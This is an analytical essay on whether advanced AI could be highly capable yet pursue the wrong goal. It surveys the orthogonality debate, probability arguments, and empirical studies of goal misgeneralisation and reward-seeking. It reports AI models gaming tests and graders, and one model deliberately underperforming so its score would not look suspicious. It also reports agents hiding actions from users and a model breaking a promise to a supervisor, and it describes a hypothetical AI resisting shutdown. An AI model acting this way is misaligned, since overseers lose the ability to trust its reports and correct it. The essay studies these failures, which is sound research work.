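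Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, suspect that the usual argument from the orthogonality thesis to fears of human extinction uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They think the first is true only if "intelligence" means general intelligence, the broad human kind in greater measure, and the second only if it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. This change of meaning would make the argument invalid.

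They then try giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, orthogonality looks doubtful. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and someone who grew up counting grains of sand could come to think it a poor use of a life. A mind that far exceeded ours should be able to do the same. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the loss of control looks doubtful instead. A chess program can beat anyone alive, but it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about things outside the game, such as its need for electricity.

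To show how odd this is, Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. In the usual stories, it can work out that it will lose if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Yet it never thinks that winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. They ask why a system that can see that its power supply is relevant would not also see that its goals need examination.

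The mathematician Olle Häggström answered them within months. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because he can't think of any mental skill that doesn't serve some goal or other. He agrees that a superintelligence could examine its final goal, and thinks it might sometimes do so. But to decide whether another goal would be better, it needs a standard, and the standard it has is its present goal. A machine with goal $U$ that considers switching to goal $V$ will keep $U$ whenever

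$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{keep } U] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{switch to } V],$$

which is nearly always the case. A paperclip maximiser that wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead will work out that this would mean fewer paperclips.

There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ of them if the maximiser adopts the stronger machine's goal. The maximiser would accept because refusing would leave fewer paperclips.

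Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider all the thoughts that the Go machine supposedly can't reach. But greater intelligence makes false conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins.

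Häggström also says that his defence would fail if an objectively true morality existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and the discovery compelled the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out. He admits that his defence is a little circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which would be false if the Tall Order held. Even if it did hold, people might not be safe, because the true morality might favour replacing them with something happier.

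This seems to answer the charge that the argument relies on two meanings, but Müller and Cannon are still right that people change their deepest goals without calculating that the change will serve the old ones. Häggström thinks this happens because people are confused about what their final goals are, if they have any. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, suggests that people's final goals may instead be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. That is hard to accept without qualification, because some people go on hunger strike. And if Häggström is right about human confusion, a trained machine might be confused in the same way. His argument gives a machine with one clear final goal a reason to keep it, but it doesn't show that training tends to produce such machines.

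### Moral learning and other learning

In a 2020 passage that Dung quotes, the philosopher Peter Railton suggested that the ability to respond well to evidence and the ability to respond well to morally relevant facts may have a common basis. Machines with high general intelligence would then tend to have both, and the moral ability would be "not easily removed without serious impairment" of their other abilities. Part of his evidence was that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. Railton did not claim that an immoral superintelligence was impossible, but if he is right, capable machines with terrible aims should be rare unless someone makes them on purpose.

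Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might give the best available answers to moral questions and write excellent ethics papers while pursuing only the goal of making paperclips.

He deals similarly with moral internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them. In a 2020 survey, 41% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are, accepted or leaned towards this view, and 45% favoured its opposite. On the strong version, nobody can sincerely judge that killing is wrong without feeling some motivation not to kill. Dung points out that this is a claim about which judgements count as sincere. If a machine declares that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, strong internalism implies only that the machine never made a sincere moral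 judgement. This also weakens Häggström's Tall Order, which depends on moral knowledge producing good conduct.

Dung's reply works against anyone who infers good aims from good moral reasoning, but it may not answer Railton, who wrote about responsiveness. Responding to someone's pain may involve more than describing it correctly. If the learning that makes a system clever also tends to make it responsive in this fuller sense, it can do so even though skills and goals are distinct.

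Dung accepts that facts about learning could overturn the thesis if they showed that a system can't acquire certain abilities without certain goals. His evidence against this comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers can train a system to excel at almost any scoring rule if the rule gives rewards often enough. Some game-playing systems, for example, move in circles to collect points instead of playing as their designers intended. But Dung is too quick to treat the scoring rule as the system's final goal, because the goal a system learns can differ from its training objective. He also leaves open whether an equally wide range of scoring rules could produce a system with broad real-world abilities, and whether his evidence applies to other training methods.

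*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further than Railton and calls evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. It therefore concludes that the paperclip story is highly unrealistic. The observation about organisms is plausible, but it only suggests that intelligence comes with some values, which may not include kindness to people. A wasp, for example, can meet its needs without being kind to people. By the same reasoning, what an AI learns should depend on what its training rewarded, which may not be what its makers wanted.

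### From possible to likely

According to this reply, a dangerous AI could know what its makers meant, but Loosemore is wrong to assume that, knowing it could be mistaken, it would drop a plan they never intended. Doubting its reasoning gives a machine no reason to drop a final goal, because it didn't reach that goal by reasoning. The combination that Hibbard, Loosemore and Pinker called contradictory is therefore coherent, and it can arise without a designer who wants the machine to fail. But the reply doesn't address the critics' argument that gradual engineering and testing would nearly always prevent such a failure.

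Both sides tend to conflate what is possible with what is likely. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on dilemmas from science fiction, presents its results as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. It concludes that general intelligence naturally brings common sense and makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. But the thesis is about what is possible, so good behaviour by some models can't refute it. Such behaviour can be evidence about what is likely, which matters more to anyone deciding what to build.

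The opposite mistake is to assume that because a machine could coherently know and not care, the first powerful machine will be like that. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the orthogonality thesis more modestly, as the claim that great skill at reasoning about means does not guarantee any particular final goal, including human welfare. That claim is compatible with a failure rate of one in two or one in a million.

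There may also be a middle case between machines being able to hold any goal and all of them ending up with the same moral one. Häggström, crediting the researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures a machine that revises its goals as moving through a space of possible goals until it settles on one. It can settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis holds in full, but in only one place if the Tall Order holds. If it could settle on any of a moderate number of goals, builders would have less freedom to choose its goals and would need to start it close enough to a good one.

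## How likely is it that the skills come out right and the goal wrong?

Kruel's argument holds up best because he claimed only that people were unlikely to build a brilliant machine with a terrible goal by accident, not that such a machine was impossible. He reasoned that an AI would have to solve some large number N of hard problems to take over the world. If its makers never wanted a takeover, the takeover would itself count as an error in their design. He asked whether people were more likely to get N things right and make that one error, or to make errors throughout the design, so that the AI botched the takeover along with much else.

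Experience suggests that a machine with the wrong goal would probably botch a takeover, since a team that makes one terrible mistake has usually made others. But Kruel needs the stronger conclusion that a machine with no serious faults in its skills probably has none in its goal either. Whether that follows depends on where the faults come from, as an example with invented numbers shows.

### Two hundred skills and one goal

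Suppose a takeover requires 200 skills, and each comes out right with a chance of 0.98, whatever happens to the others. The chance that all of them come out right is

$$0.98^{200} \approx 0.018,$$

so fewer than one project in fifty produces a machine that could take over. Suppose also that each project gives its machine a wrong goal with a chance of 0.375, regardless of how the skills turn out. The chance that a project produces a fully skilled machine with a wrong goal is then 0.018 × 0.375, or about 0.007. That looks like a victory for Kruel.

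But the number is small mostly because fully skilled machines are rare. Out of 1,000 projects, about 18 get all the skills right, and about 7 of those 18 have the wrong goal, the same share as among the projects that don't get all the skills right. The 18 are the relevant group for anyone worried about a takeover. Having many hard problems to solve makes a dangerous machine rarer, or delays it, but doesn't improve its goal. And companies that want a very capable machine will keep trying until they have one.

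Kruel could fairly object that the same people build the skills and the goal, so the two shouldn't be independent.

### When the same care produces both

Suppose instead that half of all projects are careful and half are careless. Careful projects get each skill right with a chance of 0.999 and the goal right with a chance of 0.95. For careless projects the chances are 0.95 and 0.3. Across all projects, the goal is still wrong 37.5% of the time. But a careful project gets all 200 skills right with a chance of about 0.82, and a careless one with a chance of about 0.000035. Among machines that have all the skills, the chance of a wrong goal is therefore

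$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.82 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.000035 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.82 + 0.5 \times 0.000035} \approx 0.05.$$

The strongest form of Kruel's argument is that a fully skilled machine almost certainly came from careful builders, who seldom get the goal wrong. But even a one-in-twenty rate of error would be alarming if the result were a catastrophe.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.95 probability that careful builders get the goal right. If they got it right only half the time, perhaps because they focused on making the machine capable, half of all fully skilled machines would have the wrong goal. Bensinger made a similar argument without numbers in 2013. He wrote that a programmer who can hit one small target can't necessarily hit every other one, and that far more people were working on making AI capable than on making it friendly.

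The argument can also fail if something other than care repairs the skills. For example, the machine might practise until it succeeds, so that even careless projects end up with a 0.999 chance of getting each skill right. Careful and careless projects then produce fully skilled machines equally often, so we can no longer infer from a machine's skill whether its builders were careful. The chance of a wrong goal goes back up to 0.375, even though care affects the goal as much as before.

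Kruel's argument requires that care improve both skills and goals, and that skill be good evidence of care. Skill stops being good evidence of care if something else repairs skills but not goals.

### What the world corrects

Bensinger suggested in 2013 that it is easy to put a machine in a feedback loop with reality that rewards it for being smarter, and hard to build one that rewards it for better answers to ethical dilemmas. Yudkowsky made the idea central to his case in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. When a machine has a wrong belief, he wrote, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". In training, a bad prediction produces a bad score, and the automatic procedure adjusts the network. There is more or less one right answer about what the world is like, so the corrections all push the network towards it. But many different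 goals can produce good behaviour on every case the trainers check, and nothing corrects a goal that fits those cases and goes badly wrong elsewhere.

His main evidence is human evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors only for how well they passed on their genes. It produced people who can travel to the Moon, but who enjoy sex for its own sake and invented contraception.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares compares good thinking to a well that systems slide into from many directions, because very different kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning well. The shape of the well does not determine what a system uses its thinking for, so that remains a "free parameter".

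Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AIs in video games and simulated worlds. The AIs pursue objectives that the staff describe in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and answer moral questions well. The staff conclude that alignment (getting an AI to aim at what its makers intend) was easy after all. Then one system becomes far more capable in areas well outside its training, which Soares calls a "sharp left turn". It was trained not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, and that training still works because accurate beliefs help it, but its training to accept shutdown fails because it can now see that it would achieve nothing while switched off.

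This claim is stronger than Yudkowsky's point about feedback. If Soares is right, greater skill leaves a faulty goal in place and also tends to break the restraints people had put on it.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a recent essay from the AI company Goodfire, applies the same contrast to small faults. Suppose a quirk in the training data teaches a model that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with the digit 2. When the model uses such an answer to simulate a bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, and the model may trace the error and learn to distrust its hunch. Now suppose that training meant to make a model nice also rewards a little flattery, and the model ends up wanting people to depend on it psychologically. The model may notice this desire, but whether it tries to change depends on what else it wants, because people's dependence doesn't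 cause an error like the one in the bridge simulation.

The essay adds that skill is a much broader target than niceness. If a team accidentally trains a model on the Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records, the model will recite weather data less well than planned but may still know more than before. A model may even become cleverer by learning to deceive its supervisor. A similar accident in the data meant to teach niceness could give the model a different goal.

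These examples are invented, and they make the contrast look clearer than it is, because goals also get some correction from outside. A flattering model annoys some users, and a company that loses customers will retrain it. But this correction depends on people, and a model can fool people. Yudkowsky points out that human raters make systematic errors, so a model that learned to satisfy them perfectly would learn the errors too.

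The evidence from evolution is also weaker than it looks. It shows that a powerful scoring process can produce great skill together with goals that differ from what it scored. But a single case is little evidence of how often this happens, and nobody was inspecting the results of natural selection as it went on. When Soares presents the argument, people often reply that selection wasn't a very intelligent process, or that culture explains the human leap in ability better than anything new in the brain. He grants that people who can foresee the problem have a better chance than natural selection did. The researcher Quintin Pope disputed the premises of the sharp left turn in an essay that, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, won a $50,000 first prize in a 2023 contest.

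### Slightly wrong or badly wrong?

Training may not even produce the goal that its own scoring favours. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that a trained model never fully satisfies its objective, however well people choose that objective. Let $\mathcal{L}$ measure a system's error over all the situations it will meet in use, let $f^*$ be the best possible system, and let $\hat{f}$ be the one that training delivers. The shortfall has three parts:

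$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{f}) - \mathcal{L}(f^*) = \text{approximation error} + \text{estimation error} + \text{optimisation error}.$$

Approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't represent the best system exactly. Estimation error arises because the network learns from a limited sample of situations, and optimisation error because training stops before it has found the best setting for that sample. Maier and colleagues say that none of these errors is ever zero in practice.

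They regard estimation error as the most serious, because a skewed sample changes what training rewards. If the insects in a set of photographs nearly always sit among leaves, a vision model can score well by learning to detect leaves, and may then miss an insect against another background. A goal could go wrong in the same way if what people wanted nearly always occurred alongside something else in training.

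This argument is correct but limited, because the three errors affect skills as much as goals. A model that learns chess or chemistry also falls short of the best possible player or chemist. The decomposition is therefore a reason to expect every trained goal to be a little off, but not to expect goals to come out worse than skills. Selective failure follows only if feedback from the world later corrects the errors in skill, or if a small error in a goal does far more damage than a similar error in skill.

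Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that small errors in a goal would do so much damage. People differ in their values, and even one person might end up with different values depending on how a period of reflection went. Human values therefore span a range, and an AI whose values fell within it might be no worse to live under than other people. The danger depends on how far the AI's values are from human ones and how far is too far, and nobody knows either.

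Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile because leaving out a single component can ruin everything. An AI that cared about all human values except variety might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that a face without a nose also looks terribly wrong, yet image generators almost never leave off the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might do that, just as a person listing human values might forget to include boredom. A network that learns from many examples makes smaller mistakes. Grace once saw a generated face that was neon green goo, but she thinks engineers could make such failures very rare.

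The comparison with face generators is a good answer to the claim that people must list human values by hand. It is less reassuring about a very powerful AI, which would apply its values to situations unlike any in its training, while a face generator only has to produce faces like those it learned from. It is also easier to see that a generator has produced green goo instead of a face than to see that an AI has the wrong values. Grace makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its trainers want, since its real goal could be almost anything.

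### Why goals might carry over better than skills

Some people think Soares has the comparison backwards. *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, much as most diners can tell that a meal is bad without being able to cook a good one. It cites as evidence that reward models are often much smaller than the models they score, and easier to train. If judgement is easier to learn than skill, it should stay reliable in unfamiliar situations after skill has started to fail.

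The stock reply is that judging well isn't the same as caring. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* complains that people keep confusing the two, and says nobody ever disputed that AI would be able to work out what humans want. That is fair, but it overlooks that developers can use an accurate judge to score another model's behaviour. Reliable judgement that is easy to obtain would therefore give goals some of the steady correction that beliefs get from reality. But existing judges have faults, such as reward models' tendency to score padded answers too highly, and a model in training can learn to exploit them.

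Nora Belrose and Pope argued in 2023 that developers also have far better tools for shaping an AI than anyone has for shaping a person. Developers can test a model with deceptions, threats and bribes that would be risky to try on a human. Parents, schools and governments can only influence a brain crudely and from outside, while developers can adjust the whole network directly. On this view, training should gradually remove a hidden aim that doesn't improve the model's score.

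One objection is that people can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and their brains don't erase it. Belrose and Pope answer that nobody can adjust a brain the way developers adjust a network. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* argues that almost their whole case would fail if developers trained future AI differently. Belrose replied that the arguments hold for nearly any system whose insides people can adjust directly to improve its behaviour.

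Direct access is an advantage over child-rearing, but the adjustments still depend on a score. If a wrong goal produces the same behaviour as the right one in every training case, the score does not favour the right one. Belrose and Pope's tools are therefore most useful if testers can create situations in which the two goals lead to different behaviour.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* reviews both sides and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion. It traces part of the disagreement to how much supervision each side imagines. Skills and goals can improve together in a system that people keep scoring and correcting. A system that works and learns alone for a long time still learns from its failed plans, but nobody is there to correct its goal. The supervised case is closer to the conditions under which Kruel's argument works, because the same people then shape both the system's skills and its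 goal.

### Machines with untested skills

The idea that skills don't carry over very far either might also support Kruel's argument. In an online discussion, one critic argued that early general AIs would be full of bugs outside the areas where someone had debugged them. Go programs went from good to unbeatable within months because they could play against themselves at machine speed. Self-driving cars took much longer than expected because they must handle rare events on real roads. The critic thought a takeover would be more like driving, since nobody has a training set for running a secret worldwide conspiracy. Many AIs would then be clever enough to attempt a takeover but too faulty to succeed.

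The point about feedback can be used against the people who rely on it, because if reality corrects only the skills that a system practises, the ones it has never practised may stay faulty. One opponent replied that a clever machine would know its own weaknesses. If it couldn't do a backflip, it would avoid plans that needed one, or get people to train it without revealing why. The critic answered that a long, complicated plan involving many people would always contain some steps that the machine could not rehearse.

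In the earlier arithmetic, untested skills lower the chance that all 200 work, but they don't change how often a machine with all 200 has the wrong goal. Failed attempts might change that by showing builders what was wrong with their methods while they could still fix them. The failures would have to be visible, survivable and relevant to later machines. MIRI's essay disputes that they would be relevant. Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only when a machine sees that it could defeat its makers, and expects a rapid gain in ability to break many safeguards at about the same time.

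### Does good behaviour today count as evidence?

OpenMind's staff took good answers to moral questions as a sign that alignment was easy. Real language models also learn to answer moral questions about as well as other questions, and Soares says this is not much evidence either way. He expects models to keep improving on measures of alignment before any sharp left turn, which would give people a false sense of security. He admits that this is inconvenient for his position, since people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might systems that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't specify those levels in advance.

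Soares is right that a moral quiz tests a model's knowledge more than its aims. But tests of how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations do give some evidence about its aims. If he dismissed those too, his forecast would rest mostly on the analogy with evolution and the argument about feedback, and neither provides a number to replace the invented 0.95.

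## Do today's models understand a request and still not carry it out?

The best-known early test of what a trained system aims at in unfamiliar situations used a video game, CoinRun, and a program that understood no language.

### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left edge of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the level. The network trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the network still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of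 the level.

Nobody planned this failure. The coin is at the right-hand end in the ordinary version of the game, and the reward was correct, since only the coin earned points. But during training, getting the coin and going right always led to the same score, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

The success rate alone would have hidden most of the failure, because a player running to the right often bumps into the coin by accident. In a later experiment on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

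Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable to find out what the network was heading for. The network ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so it had learned to go right, rather than to reach the wall, as a substitute for getting the coin. The critic, a second network in the same system that estimates how much reward is still to come, had learned to substitute the wall for the coin. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall and hardly changed when a coin was in view.

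The same thing happened in other games. A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In a third game, the agent earned points by opening chests, which required keys, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was carrying.

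Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill. Take the path $\tau$ that a player follows, and compare how probable it is on two explanations: that the player is an agent heading for some goal, or that it is a "device" that reacts to what is in front of it by a fixed rule. A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low and, on average,

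$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau).$$

The test was tried on artificial paths across a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading efficiently to the wrong square were goal-directed, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The test works on a grid, but the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in richer settings.

In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level, after which the agent could find them anywhere. These results are encouraging for critics who trust engineers to find and fix such faults. But the engineers had to know which two goals to separate, which is easy to guess in a game with one coin.

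The CoinRun agent is also limited as evidence in the dispute between Loosemore and Bensinger. Nobody had asked it for anything, and to judge by the critic's estimates, it hardly registered the coin. CoinRun shows that a capable agent can accidentally learn a goal its designers didn't intend. Evidence on whether a system can understand what people want and still do something else has to come from language models.

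### What did GPT-4 settle?

Language models can describe what people want, and in 2023 this reopened the old argument about how hard alignment is. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett asked whether Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should now think alignment is easier than they once thought. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, seemed to follow directions and stay within moral limits fairly well.

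Barnett argued that MIRI's writers had expected trouble with what he called value identification. He insisted that he was not accusing them of having thought AI would never understand human values. He defined value identification as the problem of producing a function that gives the value of any outcome, which you could then, in theory, connect to a machine that maximises that value. An AI that merely understands human values doesn't solve the problem, because it might lie about them or say nothing. But anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good or bad, and Barnett thought its answers were approaching those of an average person. The main reason MIRI's writers had given for expecting difficulty was that human values are complex, but a language model had learned to report them anyway.

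Yudkowsky replied that, if asked in 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict what people would say about the mother in the burning building, he would have answered "obviously yes". A model that predicts people's answers has that information in its beliefs, but his essay was about its preferences.

Others doubted that GPT-4's answers amounted to a usable function, because a judge that is sensible about ordinary cases may still fail when a much stronger machine searches for whatever the judge will approve. One participant joked that a machine told to maximise a language model's approval would convert the Earth into "SolidGoldMagikarp", a string of letters known to make some models produce nonsense. People on Barnett's side answered that nobody needs to build a utopia at once, and that an AI with common-sense morality would know not to do anything drastic and irreversible without discussing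 it first.

They also replied more directly to the charge of confusing knowledge with motivation, pointing out that models trained to follow instructions mostly do what users want as well as describe it. One participant asked Yudkowsky what would change his mind, and whether it would count against his theory if a model matched the top 1% of people at long computer tasks, generally carried out instructions as people meant them, and let its users shut it down.

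Part of this dispute is about who said what before 2023, and people can argue about that indefinitely. Barnett seems right that AI systems gained a workable understanding of ordinary human values much earlier than in the old stories, while they were still too weak to threaten anyone. This doesn't establish whether trainers can get a model to act on that understanding.

This history largely fits the software trend Kruel described. Models have become better at understanding what people mean and, for most everyday requests, at doing it. His assumption that the two keep improving together is doubtful.

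In the same discussions, one user had regularly asked ChatGPT for about a year to "write a non-rhyming poem", and it nearly always wrote one that rhymed. It could explain what rhyme was in a separate session, and when the user complained, it could point out the rhymes but then wrote more of them. An older and much weaker OpenAI model, which had not been through the same later training, wrote unrhymed verse without difficulty, though the verse was terrible. Another participant attributed ChatGPT's failure to a lack of intelligence, but the most likely explanation is that training on people's preferences had hidden an ability the model still had, which OpenAI is very unlikely to have intended.

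### Models that cheat and can say so

Rhyming poems are harmless, but the problem is more serious when models write software. Their work often counts as a success if it passes automatic tests, and a model can sometimes pass the tests without doing the task.

In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI models, described many such cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a post by Sydney Von Arx, Lawrence Chan and Beth Barnes. OpenAI's model o3 cheated by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the set-up. It did this in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. When METR afterwards asked o3 ten times whether its approach matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

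*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, an informal comparison of five models, also found that o3 gamed its tasks by far the most, and often did so after being told not to. Misunderstanding is a less plausible explanation for gaming a task despite such instructions than for the shortcuts in the 2019 summaries, where nobody had told the labellers to mark down copying.

The problem has persisted as models have improved. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases from 2026 in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, took steps that clearly went against what the user intended. In 25 of these, the agent went beyond the task and made some attempt to hide it, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. None of the agents managed to disable monitoring or erase the record of what they had done.

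We can't estimate how often this happens from the catalogue. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but included only the 18 that looked most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 cases came from public documents, mostly Anthropic's reports on its own models, so a company that publishes more will seem to have more incidents. But METR left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these agents were doing ordinary work or taking ordinary tests of ability.

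*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. A newer and more capable model did worse than its predecessors, which is not what one would expect from Kruel's trend, though he could fairly answer that METR caught the cheating.

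Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, in which a model got hold of a task's correct answers without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution than it could have, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Whose wishes does the model follow?

A model's confession is weak evidence of what guided it at the time. Chatbots tend to agree with users who sound critical, and a question about the user's intentions hints at the answer. Stronger evidence would be that the model's behavior changes with its beliefs about what will score well.

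Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI designed an experiment to measure "reward-seeking", the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is whatever process scores the model's output. Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model trying to satisfy its grader behaves identically to one trying to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

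Simply telling the model that the two disagree doesn't work well, because capable models recognise the test. In one trial, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

The researchers therefore changed what the model believed by fine-tuning it on thousands of generated documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. The documents described a fictional world in which graders and OpenAI's leadership disagree about a harmless point of style. For example, graders might prefer double quotation marks in code while the leadership prefers single ones. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents covered only what each party prefers and never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

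Let $R$ be the share of programs in which a copy uses double quotation marks. The measure of reward-seeking is then

$$R(\text{grader: double, leadership: single}) - R(\text{grader: single, leadership: double}).$$

A model that always follows the grader scores 1, and one that always follows the leadership scores −1. The researchers added the second party after a simpler version failed. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law required a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must support European law and adopted the style, so its behaviour showed little about whom it was following.

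The researchers checked the method on three models, each trained to please a known party (users, graders or the leadership). On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it was slightly off for the model trained to please users, which it showed still leaning towards the grader. The researchers blame weak training of that model rather than the measure. Their explanation is plausible, but it also favours their own method.

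Then they applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, copies that OpenAI had saved at different stages of one long run of reinforcement learning. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the other party was the user, the leadership or European law. This growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uneven on the other two. When two parties other than the grader disagreed, the model's preferences between them changed much less.

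Quotation marks have no bearing on safety, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
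|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise nearly as often before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished did little to make it dishonest. The large change came from learning that the grader wanted honesty. The early checkpoint became more honest under both sets of documents, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty at length. A second test, in which the model had a reason to falsify official reports, showed the same pattern.

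The model's written reasoning sometimes makes the conflict explicit. In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure, and that graders usually check whether the tests pass. It planned to make the promise and then use the tool anyway, wrote "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor," and went ahead. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gives an example that needed no fictional documents. A user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

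The researchers picked these examples because they were striking, but each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. These results are the closest thing so far to an experimental version of Bensinger's genie. The late checkpoint could keep its promise, since it nearly always did when it believed honesty would score well. It also knew what the leadership wanted, but its behavior depended mostly on the grader.

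Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. A model can learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without generally seeking the grader's approval, and a model that does seek it may behave perfectly as long as the grader is good. The two seem to be connected, though. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks, which they learned to pass by editing the test files. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. In the other, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had already noticed that the second model picked up cheating less readily.

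There are good reasons not to generalise far from these results. The evidence of growth comes from a single training run, and OpenAI never released these checkpoints to the public. Safety training might have removed the tendency, or it might only have taught the model that graders reward honesty. The tasks were mostly short. The researchers had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked, so if they found nothing in a new model, they couldn't tell whether the model was sound or the documents were poor. Fine-tuning on millions of words of fiction may have changed the models in ways nobody checked. A more capable model might also notice that someone has tampered with its beliefs.

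### Or are the failures mostly random?

In all these cases, the model fails purposefully. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hot Mess of AI* that capable models don't usually fail this way. They expect future accidents to look more like industrial accidents, in which a system does something senseless, than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Their method is to give a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors into two parts:

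$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. A model that picks the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question every time has only bias. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and close to 1 if nearly all its error comes from variance.

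Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two smaller OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. Their clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became. Hard questions take longer, so difficulty could explain some of this, but the pattern remained when the researchers divided attempts at the same question into longer and shorter ones. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer attempts were considerably more scattered.

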